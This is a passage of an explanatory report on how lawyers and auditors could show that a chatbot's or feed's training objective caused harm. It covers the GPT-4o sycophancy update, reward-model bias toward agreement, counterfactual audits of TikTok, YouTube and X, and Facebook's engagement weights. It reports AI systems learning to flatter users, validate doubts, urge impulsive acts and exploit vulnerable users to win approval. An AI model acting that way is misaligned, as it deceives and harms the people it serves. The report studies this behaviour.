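Irvine and colleagues used a reward model to choose among a chatbot's draft replies during conversations, much as a feed chooses among posts, and left the chatbot's own parameters unchanged. A claimant with access to the drafts could therefore swap the objective and immediately see which replies changed. The study is strong evidence that an engagement objective alters what people do, but it did not measure sycophancy or harm.

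### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial chatbot is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. Besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

In its first account, published that week, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of shaping the model. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said it believed that its changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Those changes included a new reward signal based on the ratings. OpenAI said the ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback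 can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this could happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose that signal scores agreement with a false claim 0.4 lower than correction, while user ratings score it 0.6 higher. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, agreeing lowers the reward by 0.2, and with beta at 0.25 the rate of agreement falls from 30 per cent to 16 per cent. If the two signals have equal weight, agreeing raises the reward by 0.1 and the rate rises from 30 per cent to 39 per cent. OpenAI has not published the real weights in either account, and a claimant would want them for both versions.

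OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI put the approval of users who had tried the model ahead of the testers' doubts, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

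The company thus used user approval twice, as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model. A test that measures approval is a poor way to catch a model that has learned to win approval in the wrong way. For a negligence claim, the testers' overruled objections may matter more than the reward signal, because they show that the company had been warned.

*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up data, and that any use of such data is risky. OpenAI did not call all use of the data risky, but it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

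These accounts are unusually frank, and lawyers suing OpenAI over ChatGPT will probably quote them. But the accounts don't fully prove that the thumbs-up signal caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It has not reported retraining the April model without that signal, which would show how much the signal contributed.

### Other possible causes

A defendant can accept that its chatbot was sycophantic but deny that training it on user approval was the cause. Testing each alternative explanation requires a different comparison.

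| Possible cause | What a test should change | What it should keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stages of training | Whether the model has yet had preference training | The model's earlier training and the test questions |
| Standing instructions or persona | The system prompt | The trained model |
| Memory | The stored information about the user | The trained model and the question |
| Long conversations | The length and subject of what came before | The trained model and the final question |
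| The reward for approval | The reward | The starting model, the training prompts and everything in the list above |

The most serious challenge is that models may already be sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. Researchers have disagreed about this for years. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a 2023 study found sycophancy in models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, but that the finding did not hold for OpenAI's base models.

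Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives the models' sycophancy rates after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and preference training. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50.

| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Agrees with the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
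|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66 → 53 → 48% | 71 → 92 → 92% | 41 → 77 → 74% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78 → 61 → 64% | 72 → 80 → 82% | 53 → 84 → 88% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59 → 51 → 45% | 72 → 85 → 92% | 48 → 75 → 74% |

Preference training raised the rate of sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, and on the two tests of opinions and self-image, much of it had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. A company could use this to argue that any fault lay in its data. The company might still be liable, since developers also choose the example answers, but the argument would weaken a claim that the reward for approval was the defect.

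The study has three relevant limits. Many of the example answers were written by other companies' chatbots, which had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from human ratings. The three developers also used fixed, published sets of paired replies rather than a stream of ratings from a product's own users. Finally, an average near zero can hide opposite changes. If reward models score agreement higher on a third of prompts and correction higher on the rest, as Shapira and colleagues found, training could make a model more sycophantic on the first group and less sycophantic on the second while its overall score barely changed. Yang and colleagues did not split their prompts this way.

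Earlier training also doesn't easily explain the GPT-4o episode. It may be why the model was somewhat sycophantic to begin with, but this update made it noticeably more so. OpenAI describes such updates as new rounds of the training that follows pretraining.

Standing instructions can have large effects. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through the consumer apps and through the developer interfaces. Many questions came from a Reddit forum, from people who asked whether they had behaved badly and were told by readers that they had. The apps were generally more sycophantic, and in the most extreme comparison the odds of a sycophantic reply were over seven times higher. On one measure, however, DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app, where it told both parties to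 the same quarrel that they were in the right in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent through the developer interface.

If the app and the developers' interface use the same trained model, training cannot explain the differences between them. Apps add instructions, safety filters and sometimes memory, and Klem and Peters could not tell which of these was responsible. A claimant therefore needs the system prompt from the date of the conversation as well as the training records. Most studies of sycophancy test models through a developers' interface, so their results may not apply to the product that the injured person used.

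OpenAI said that memory, the stored information about a user, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in a controlled test. They gave 14 commercial and open models 3,298 questions from invented users, with and without a short profile of the user. Adding the user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while adding somebody else's made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

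The same study suggests that length alone does not cause sycophancy in long conversations. A long exchange about science and mathematics before the question slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, by 1.5 points, while a personal conversation of similar length raised it by about 2. However, the researchers wrote these conversations into the prompt in advance, so the test leaves out the feedback in a real conversation, where the chatbot reads its own earlier flattering replies before writing the next one.

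The differences between models were far larger than the average effect of any profile or conversation. Without a profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent. Companies can evidently build chatbots that seldom do this, though the comparison does not show which part of their training made the difference. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in flattery over time.

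Memory and approval training can also work together. A user's profile may trigger flattery only because training taught the model which users reward it, in which case both the profile and the objective would be causes. To find out, a company would have to train one version of the model with the approval reward and one without, then test each with and without a profile. Williams and colleagues came closest to running this test. Before training, their model gave almost no harmful advice to users of either background. After training, changing the user's background was enough to make the model give such advice.

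## What audits can show without access to the company's systems

Only OpenAI can retrain its April 2025 model without the thumbs-up signal, just as only TikTok can run its feed on a different objective. Until a court orders a company to disclose its records, a claimant has to rely on what anyone can learn by using the product and recording what it does.

The main tool is the counterfactual audit, which compares what a system did with what it would have done had one thing been different. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define it for feeds. Let Y be the outcome the auditor measures, such as the share of toxic posts an account sees. Let s₀ be the actual condition, such as a profile with a stated age of 25, and s₁ the altered one, such as an age of 55. Let π be the rule by which the account decides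 what to like or skip. The effect of the change is

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where E means the average over many runs, since feeds are partly random. If the "older" account also followed a different rule, the comparison would mix the platform's response to age with its response to behaviour. Only the rule has to stay the same. The two accounts may end up liking different posts because the platform showed them different posts, and that is part of the effect.

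An outsider can change an account's viewing history or stated age, the wording of a prompt or, with a browser extension, the order of posts on the screen. These changes leave the platform's algorithm, including its objective, the same. To measure the effect of the objective, an auditor would have to run the same accounts on two versions of the platform with different objectives, and outsiders have access to only one.

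An auditor who doesn't know what users would have done without a recommender can easily blame it for too much. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Counts of such clicks have led to estimates that recommenders generate 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity, but some of those shoppers would have searched for a hat anyway. Similarly, a count of the self-harm videos that an app recommended to a teenager may include some that the teenager would have searched for anyway.

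### Test accounts

Many auditors use sock puppets, which are test accounts run by a program. The program trains each account by watching chosen videos, then records what the platform recommends. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) analysed 323 week-long trials of this kind in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. Each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8 per cent more content matching their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 per cent more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did.

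The skew remained after the researchers adjusted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers, so visible popularity does not explain it. But TikTok also relies on how long people watch each video, which outsiders cannot see. Either an engagement objective or a deliberate political preference could have produced the skew.

The study also had practical problems common in this work. The team ran 567 trials and had to exclude 244, some because TikTok had detected and closed the accounts. Fewer than a quarter of the recommended videos had the transcripts needed to classify them. After 11 November 2024, stronger bot detection ended the data collection. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), YouTube no longer offers a data service that once made such audits fairly easy. A company can therefore make an outside audit much harder, whether or not it means to.

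Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to give several TikTok accounts exactly the same past. They recorded the data that one account's app sent to TikTok about the videos it had watched, then sent matching data from new accounts that had watched nothing. TikTok recommended about as many cooking videos to four such clones as to the original, and far fewer to three fresh accounts. The researchers could then make the clones of a cooking enthusiast behave differently:

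| What the account did with cooking videos | Their share of the next recommendations |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history. TikTok could use this to argue that users control their feeds, although the "Not Interested" button is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press. The effect could also wear off. In 15 longer runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then began watching it again. The topic came back in 5 runs where the accounts had used the button and in 11 where they had only skipped the videos. Real users have more than one interest and are rarely so persistent, so these rates may not apply to them.

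Morosini and colleagues had GPT-4o play 14 invented Americans with different backgrounds and politics so that their test accounts would behave less mechanically. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the 2024 election, and gave some of them a different age, apparent gender or location while keeping the same character. Averaged over all the characters, no change had a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. But 26 of 252 effects on individual characters were significant at the 5 per cent level, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. The researchers treat the analysis of individual characters as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. Still, the results suggest that a company could truthfully report equal treatment on average while treating some kinds of user differently.

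### Accounts that only follow recommendations

A person who watches partisan videos on YouTube might have found even more partisan ones without its recommendations. To test this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, selected 125 viewing histories of real Americans, including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations, with one taking the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

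On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In another experiment, when accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

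This is good evidence against a claim that YouTube's recommender was making partisan viewers more extreme in the early 2020s. It does not apply to the algorithm YouTube used before major changes in 2019, which the researchers could not recreate. It also covers only desktop viewing, and the accounts compressed months of watching into two or three days.

The real people had already been using YouTube with its recommendations, so what the study counts as their own preference may partly be the result of earlier recommendations. The experiment on X gives reason to take this seriously, because people kept following activists after they had turned the algorithm off. The study also measured partisanship and not time spent, so it could miss a recommender that moderates viewers' politics while keeping them watching late into the night.

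### Data donated by users

Auditors can ask real users to donate their data instead of creating artificial users. Volunteers download their viewing histories from a platform, or install software that records their feeds, and give the records to researchers. Morosini and colleagues consider audits of recruited users realistic because both the users' behaviour and the platform's response are genuine. But recruiting people is expensive, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Donated records also show only what people saw, because researchers cannot change a volunteer's history to test what the platform would have shown them otherwise.

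An injured person's own viewing history is more valuable than any test account, because it lists what they actually watched. An expert could in principle copy that history into new accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did with artificial histories, and vary one thing at a time. But the recommendations would come from today's algorithm, not the one in use when the person became ill.

### Prompts that differ only in the user's opinion

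Counterfactual audits are easier with chatbots, because an auditor can ask the same question twice in fresh conversations and change one sentence. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a short statement of the user's view to each of 1,500 texts, once in favour of an answer and once against it. Their score for sycophancy is

S = log₁₀ [(P(yes | user leans yes) + τ) / (P(yes | user leans no) + τ)]

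where τ is one millionth, added to avoid dividing by zero. A model that answers yes 60 per cent of the time when the user leans yes, and 30 per cent when the user leans no, scores log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A score of zero means that the user's opinion made no difference.

When the six models judged whether people on Reddit had behaved badly, their average scores ranged from 0.13 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 0.52 (Mistral Large 3). This means the models were roughly 1.3 to 3.3 times as likely to say someone had behaved badly when the user suggested it. On contested debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero, so it tended to lean away from the user's view.

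Such scores are easy to misread. Mistral scored 5.97 when choosing between two answers because it picked the first answer about 93 per cent of the time when the user favoured it and never when the user opposed it. That doesn't mean the user's view made a choice almost a million times more likely, and the same answers would score about 2 with τ at 0.01. The models also had to answer in a single word, which is very unlike a long conversation with someone in distress. Tests in which the user disputes a correct answer, like one that Yang and colleagues used, are a little closer to conversation.

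Even a perfect test of this kind would not identify the training objective. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told them to prioritise accuracy. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy but made the models too cold more often. The rate of this failure rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent for GPT-6-Astra, and from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model had the same training under both prompts, so the change came entirely from the instructions.

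### Cen and Shah's test for feeds

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes a legal rule based on paired comparisons, under which a regulator would require a platform's algorithm to behave similarly for specified pairs of inputs. For example, left-leaning and right-leaning users should receive similar medical articles about COVID-19. The auditor runs the algorithm on both inputs and compares the feeds. The auditor doesn't need the platform's code or personal data, and the users can be hypothetical. But the platform has to let the auditor submit inputs directly, which is more access than a researcher with test accounts has.

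The auditor treats each feed as a sample from a statistical process and estimates that process's parameters. With a single parameter θ, the algorithm fails if

(θ₁ − θ₂)² × I ≥ (2/m) × c

Here m is the number of posts in each feed, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a single post indicates θ. The cut-off c comes from the chi-squared distribution and is 3.84 if the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

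Suppose θ is the share of articles that are sceptical of vaccines, and it is 20 per cent in one feed and 30 per cent in the other. I is then 1/(0.2 × 0.8), or 6.25, and the left side is 0.0625. The right side is 0.077 with 100 articles in each feed, so the algorithm passes, but it falls to 0.038 with 200 articles, so the algorithm fails with the same gap. An algorithm may therefore pass only because the sample was small.

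Cen and Shah prove that, as feeds grow longer, the test wrongly fails an algorithm that treats both inputs alike at most 5 per cent of the time. They also prove that no other unbiased test with the same false-alarm rate catches more violations when there is one parameter, but they do not prove this for several parameters. They interpret a pass to mean that even a very gullible user's decisions would not reveal which of the two feeds the user had seen.

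The proof assumes that the algorithm draws each post independently, which is untrue of a feed that avoids showing similar posts in a row. The proof also covers only one pair at a time. An auditor who tested 20 independent pairs would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so the rule would have to allow a few failures.

Passing the test guarantees nothing about the platform's objective. Cen and Shah deliberately leave the objective unspecified, so it could be clicks or time spent. They also prove that under certain conditions a platform can pass without reducing whatever it maximises, for instance by making each feed more varied. A feed that kept boys and girls awake equally late would pass a test that compared the two groups.

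A follow-up paper, *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023), proposes comparing each person's feed with a baseline feed that reflects that user's own choices. This comparison more closely matches a complaint about ranking, but a large difference from the baseline would still not show what the platform was maximising.

### Twenty pairs that agree

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a feed maximises clicks or satisfaction. The auditor gives the feed 21 pairs of items and sees which item it ranks first in each pair. Only the company can see the predictions in this invented table.

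| Pair | First item: clicks, satisfaction | Second item: clicks, satisfaction | Chosen for clicks | Chosen for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 (typical values) | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.40 | First | First |
| 21 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.70 | First | Second |

The feed's choices on all 20 pairs fit both objectives. This would often happen in practice, because people tend to click on things they end up liking. If the two objectives disagreed on 5 per cent of all pairs, an auditor who drew 20 at random would have a 36 per cent chance of finding no disagreement. If they disagreed on 1 per cent, the auditor would need to draw 299 pairs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one disagreement. These rare disagreements could still matter a great deal if they mostly involved vulnerable users, like the 2 per cent whom the simulated therapy chatbot learned to exploit.

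If the feed selects the first item in the 21st pair, the auditor can rule out that it is maximising satisfaction alone. It could still be maximising clicks, a mixture with at least 73 per cent of the weight on clicks, or something the auditor never considered, such as comments. The auditor could not recover the exact weights from any number of pairs, because doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged.

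A good auditor would look for pairs like the 21st instead of choosing pairs at random. Clickbait is an obvious candidate because people click on it and then regret it. But the auditor has to guess what the platform predicts for each item, and a wrong guess can make a satisfaction objective look like a click objective.

Published code may not reveal what a system is built to optimize. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that outside tests can show how a system behaves but not why, so they examined the code that X released in 2025. It named 30 ranking weights but set them all to zero by default, because X kept the real values elsewhere. It also referred to 17 engagement weights from 2023 in files that the current feed no longer ran, so a careless expert could have blamed X for an objective it had abandoned. X has since published weights, but outsiders cannot confirm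 that the published code is the code X runs.

### How much, and to whom

A claimant who names a behaviour as the defect may not need to identify the training objective at first. Outside audits can often show that the behaviour occurs, how much of it users receive, and which users receive the most. In Morosini and colleagues' audit, toxic posts made up 3.9 per cent of X's chronological feed and about 5.4 per cent of its algorithmic one, a relative increase of 39 per cent. An honest expert would give both the absolute and the relative figures. The relative increase was 80 per cent for accounts with left-leaning characters, and there was no significant change for those with right-leaning characters. Like other comparisons with chronological order, these figures describe the whole feed, not the ranking alone.

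Some results help the company. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, trained some accounts only on polarising topics and then let them watch cooking videos as well. At first, most of the videos shown to accounts trained on vaccines or climate change were about neither their topic nor cooking. Cooking dominated only towards the end of the 15 days, and the eight climate accounts received six climate videos between them over the whole period. US politics, by contrast, grew to between 60 and 80 per cent of the feed. A company accused of promoting vaccine misinformation could cite the vaccine result, though the accounts' steady interest in cooking may have made it easy for TikTok to move them to other topics.

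Pecher and colleagues also cite research that found no difference in exposure to harmful content between young people's and adults' accounts on TikTok. TikTok could use this finding to deny that it targets children, though a claimant could respond that the company was not protecting them either.

Audits also go out of date. Ibrahim and colleagues found a Republican skew on TikTok in 2024. But in January 2026, four accounts that Pecher and colleagues had trained equally on both sides of US politics received mostly left-leaning videos. The two teams used different methods, so the algorithm may not have changed, but someone harmed in 2022 could not safely rely on either result.

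## What internal records, reward models and retraining can show

Someone harmed in 2022 could learn more from the company's files than from any audit run today. The company may still have that year's ranking weights, test results and the messages in which staff argued about them. A chatbot maker may also have the reward model and saved copies of the chatbot from different points in training.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that sending prompts and reading replies is not enough, because nobody can try every possible input and a developer who knows the test can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying flaw. At the time, outside auditors of leading models could do little more than that. The paper distinguishes "white-box" access to a model's parameters and internal activity from "outside-the-box" access to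 code, training data, documents and internal test results. Outside-the-box access matters more for a claim about an objective, because it lets an auditor trace a behaviour to a decision that somebody made.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that an informative audit still requires at least querying the system, because only query results are guaranteed to match how it behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, because a claimant needs queries or logs to show what the product did and internal records to show why. Records alone are not enough, since a design document may describe a very different model from the one the company released.

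### Documents and weights

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a mismatch between written rules and a fitted reward model. The researchers had Gemma, an open model from Google, choose between replies by following the constitution written for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices, and it favoured sycophancy anyway. A company therefore cannot prove that it trained a chatbot against flattery just by producing a document that prohibits flattery.

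Launch criteria, the conditions a change must meet before release, are often more revealing because they affect what ships. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) found in US litigation records that TikTok's leaders initially required new screen-time tools to reduce use by no more than 5 per cent. Under that rule, a tool that cut use by 10 per cent would fail however much it improved users' sleep. The rule is strong evidence of how the company traded safety against use, but not of what it trained its feed to maximise.

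The ranking weights settle that question for a feed, if the claimant has the right ones. Companies constantly test new weights on some of their users, so two people's feeds may be ranked for different objectives on the same day. The claimant therefore needs the record of which version each account received. An expert who also has the saved predictions can rank the old posts again under other weights. But the new ranking won't show what the user would have done next, and those reactions would have changed the predictions for every later visit.

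### Tests the company has already run

An A/B test randomly gives different users different versions of a product. If two versions of a feed differ only in the weight their objective puts on comments, any systematic difference in what the two groups see or do comes from that weight. No outside experiment described so far isolates one term of a commercial feed's objective as cleanly, and a large platform may have hundreds of these tests in its logs.

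The main weakness is that companies mostly measure engagement, but their logs also record when people use an app. According to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing the social media companies, Meta had calculated that 43.3 per cent of teenagers used Instagram between midnight and 4 a.m. at least once a week. An expert could compare that figure between the two groups in an old test of ranking weights, even if nobody at the company had done so. The expert should choose the outcome before opening the data, to avoid mistaking a chance difference for an effect.

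Company tests are also large enough to detect rare harms. Suppose a change in weights raises the share of users with a serious problem from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. A test needs about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase. A big platform could easily test that many, whereas the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had 9,386 people in total.

Most A/B tests are short, so they can miss effects that build up slowly, such as worsening sleep. A holdout group, which stays on the old version for months or years while everyone else gets the new one, can reveal these effects. But if the company releases 30 changes in that time, the holdout measures only their combined effect. People in the holdout also see posts by writers who have adapted to the new ranking, so the comparison can understate what the change did.

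An internal experiment may also make a different comparison from the one the claimant needs. The school districts' brief describes "Project Mercury", for which Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project. The brief presents this as concealment, while Meta says the method was flawed, as ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research after it found ‘evidence’* reports. Meta's internal explanation was that bad press had biased the participants' answers. That concern is reasonable, because people know when they have quit Facebook and may report what they expect to feel. But even a perfect version of Mercury would have compared using Facebook with not using it, whereas *Soule* calls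 for a comparison with Facebook minus the defect. An A/B test of weights makes that comparison, and its users don't know which version they have.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed shows how much records can establish about an objective. In late 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less. According to internal documents that Metz reported on for CNN, the company planned a new ranking metric that December, called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and launched it in early 2018. MSI gave points for each type of interaction and accounted for the relationship between the people involved.

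The points strongly favoured discussion. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* lists 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a written comment, depending on its length. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, the fivefold weight on emoji reactions came a year before the 2018 change, so a lawyer who blamed it on that change would have the wrong date. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so indicated a stronger emotional response than a like.

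*Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, a Washington Post article excerpted in Machine Learning Times, quotes a Facebook employee's warning that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible". The company's research on angry reactions confirmed this concern in 2019. Nieman Lab notes that NewsWhip, an outside analytics firm, also found that year that Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

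People who wrote posts changed their behaviour too. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained an email to Facebook from Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's pieces on animals and self-care did poorly. Political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told Facebook's researchers that the change had "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. Publishers and parties have an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own choices. If they were right, though, an A/B test of MSI would have missed much of the effect, because both groups of users would have seen the angrier posts.

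Facebook later reversed part of the design, and by September 2020 a reaction earned between 0 and 2 points. Setting the weight of "angry" to zero had no effect on engagement, according to the blog post *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. According to Newser's summary of the Journal's reporting, Mark Zuckerberg had resisted some earlier proposals because they might reduce engagement.

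Facebook says MSI was meant to improve people's experience. Canal Meio quoted its spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company had tested various versions before launch and done significant research. This helps Facebook show that it took care. A claimant could also request the results for the rejected versions, which would show what Facebook knew about the alternatives in 2017.

These records are good evidence of what the objective was, when it changed and how it affected the feed. They do not show that the objective injured anyone, because misinformation and quarrels are not injuries in themselves. They are also incomplete. Gizmodo, which published some of the leaked files, called them "unfiltered, if fragmented".

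### Scoring the reward model

Testing a reward model is cheap. An expert can repeat on the company's own reward model what Shapira and colleagues did with public ones, scoring replies that agree with a mistaken user and replies that correct the user. For each prompt, the expert calculates

D = average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting

and reports the share of prompts on which D is above zero. Only differences within a prompt mean anything. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 10 to the reward of every reply to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so an expert must not compare the score of a reply about vaccines with that of a reply about divorce. The expert should also compare the highest-scoring replies of each kind, as Shapira and colleagues did, because averages can mislead.

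An expert who has the reward model's parameters can try removing the bias to see what changes. In *One Bias After Another*, researchers found a direction in reward models' internal activity that separated agreement from disagreement, then cancelled it. On one set of questions, this cut the rate at which one reward model switched to the user's wrong answer from 36.5 to 16 per cent. For another model, on multiple-choice mathematics, the rate rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent. Such edits are not yet reliable enough to show what an unbiased reward would have been.

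A biased reward model doesn't prove that the chatbot learned the bias. Other reward signals may have outweighed it, and training can only reinforce replies that the chatbot produces. If the chatbot never produced a certain form of flattery during training, that flattery wasn't reinforced, even if the reward model would have scored it highly.

### Retraining with one term changed

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, help show what the chatbot learned. If the last checkpoint before preference training rarely flatters users and the first one after it often does, something in that stage caused the change. The comparison takes little work if the company kept the files. But it cannot show whether the cause was the reward or the prompts used in that stage, or which of several reward signals was responsible. OpenAI's April 2025 update left the same uncertainty.

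A retraining test can separate them. It trains two versions of a model that differ only in the objective:

1. Start every run from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and the same amount of computing.
2. Change one reward term, such as the signal from thumbs-up ratings, and leave the others alone.
3. Train several models of each version, varying only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the data.
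4. Choose the tests of behaviour, and how large a difference would matter, before training begins.
5. Test every model with the product's real system prompt, and have graders score the replies without knowing which version wrote them.
6. Report the result of every run, including the spread between runs of the same version.

Step 3 is easy to skip because each extra run costs money, but the seed alone can change a model noticeably. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 for small models trained on the same data with different seeds, although every one was more harmful than the model it started from. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used two different rewards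 to train models to decide when to interrupt a conversation. The models scored 0.520 and 0.549, a gap small enough that the seed could explain it.

These invented figures illustrate what this means for a claimant. Each is the percentage of test questions on which a model flattered the user.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the thumbs-up reward | 31 | 38 | 36 | 35 |
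| Without it | 29 | 33 | 34 | 32 |

An expert who trained each version only once could have found that the reward added 9 points of flattery (38 against 29) or removed 3 (31 against 34). All six runs together give an estimated increase of 3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −4 to 10. Ten runs of each version with the same spread would narrow the interval to roughly 0 to 6, which is barely enough to conclude that the reward increased flattery.

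In step 2, the expert must decide what to do with the weight of the missing term. In the earlier example of two equally weighted signals, the model agreed with a false claim 39 per cent of the time. With the user ratings deleted, the formula gives 16 per cent if the primary signal stays at half weight and 8 per cent if it takes the full weight. Both are fair readings of "the same model without the ratings", so a careful expert would run both.

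Changing one term of the objective can also affect other behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that training a model to exploit only a reward model's bias toward long answers also made it more sycophantic, and that training it to exploit only the bias toward sycophancy also made its answers longer. A company could therefore argue that a reward for length was the real cause of the harm, and the expert would need a third set of training runs to respond.

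### Cost and smaller models

The test repeats only the later stage of training, with every run starting from a checkpoint saved after pretraining. Even so, 20 runs cost 20 times as much as one, and a company would strongly object to doing this with its largest model. An expert may have to use a smaller model instead.

There is some evidence that results from smaller models carry over to larger ones. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes a study of code-writing models trained with three different filters on the tests that determined their reward. The models had 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, with three seeds for each. The paper reports that stricter filtering led to more programs that exceeded their time or memory limits at both sizes. The smaller models varied more between seeds, by about 0.7 to 1 percentage point compared with less than 0.5 for the larger ones, so a smaller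 model used as a stand-in may need more runs.

That study concerned code, and its two models were much closer in size than a laboratory model and a leading chatbot may be. Sycophancy might carry over less well, since a small model may not detect hints about which users like flattery. An experiment on a stand-in model resembles proof of general causation, because it shows that a reward can produce a behaviour. Only retraining the company's own model can show that the reward produced the behaviour in the product.

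### Searching the finished model

If the company has lost its training records, an expert can try to infer the objective from the finished model. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a range of objectives consistent with a model's behaviour and narrow that range as more evidence comes in. They tested the method on a model trained to be less toxic. Training with the inferred objective reduced toxicity about as much as training with the real one. This is promising, but a sensible court would want to see the method work on a commercial chatbot with several competing reward signals.

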